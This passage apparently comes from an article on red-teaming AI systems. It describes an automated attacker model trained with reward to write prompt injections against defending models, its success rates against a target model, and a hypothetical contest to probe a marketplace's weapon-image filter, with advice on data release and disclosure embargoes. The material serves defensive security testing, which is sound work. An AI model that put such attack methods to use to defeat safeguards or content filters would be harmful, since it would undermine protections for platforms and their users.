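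OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a replica of the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios and human attackers in 13 per cent. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts each side made. If the human results come from the original contest, participants were dividing their time between 13 models, so the figures probably overstate the advantage GPT-Red would have with equal effort. Even so, it clearly found many attacks that people had missed.

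An internal attacker such as OpenAI's GPT-Red limits leaks much better than a contest, because there are no participants who could keep copies of the attacks. But if someone stole GPT-Red, it could be more dangerous than any contest dataset, since it can write new attacks for new targets. For this reason, OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases.

GPT-Red can't provide an independent test of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but the model had trained on that tool's attacks, so other attackers might succeed more often. Automated tools may also keep rewording the same few tricks, as the experiment with two such tools suggested. Outsiders can't use GPT-Red to compare models from different companies.

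OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers. In November 2026 it raised its top reward for critical security flaws to nearly $172,000 and planned further testing with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Public contests have not shrunk. Gray Swan's contest that month drew 4,508 people, who found 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million messages.

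Automated attackers seem to reduce the need for contests mainly at large companies that want attacks as training data. Smaller companies may not be able to afford an automated attacker, and customers still need evidence that doesn't come from the seller.

### A decision about 1,000 photographs

Suppose the marketplace is about to publish 1,000 labelled validation photographs for a contest on its weapon filter. About 100 show weapons, and 60 show knives close to the line between allowed and banned.

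Participants can write an attack program without these photographs. They need to know the file format and the categories, and they need a few pictures to check that the program runs. Staff could take 50 new photographs of obvious weapons and obvious kitchenware. The new pictures would contain nothing an outsider couldn't photograph at home, and they would not reveal how the company labels borderline knives. Using fewer pictures would not protect the filter much by itself, since Sun and colleagues' attack was still effective with 50 images.

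The company could then use its 1,000 validation photographs as the secret test set. Participants would upload one program a day for 30 days, and the company would run each one in a closed network against a copy of the live filter. A stand-in would be safer, but the company wants to find weaknesses in the filter it actually uses. Participants would see a score rounded to a whole per cent.

Some participants would finish with programs that work on the real website, so the rules could require everyone to keep their methods private for 90 days while the company retrains the filter and reruns the winning programs against it. If the best program's success rate falls from 40 to 2 per cent, the company can publish the methods with little risk. If it falls only to 25 per cent, the company could publish a general description, share the programs with researchers who sign an agreement, and have moderators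 check more listings by hand. The 90-day rule wouldn't stop a dishonest participant, so moderators should be on alert from the first day of the contest.

The company might still want to publish real validation photographs, for instance to help researchers build better filters. Published photographs are less reliable for checking the filter, because any public model the company later builds on may have been trained on them. The company should therefore collect and label replacements first. It could then publish the ordinary photographs, leaving out those of the 60 borderline knives unless it has already told sellers exactly which knives it bans.
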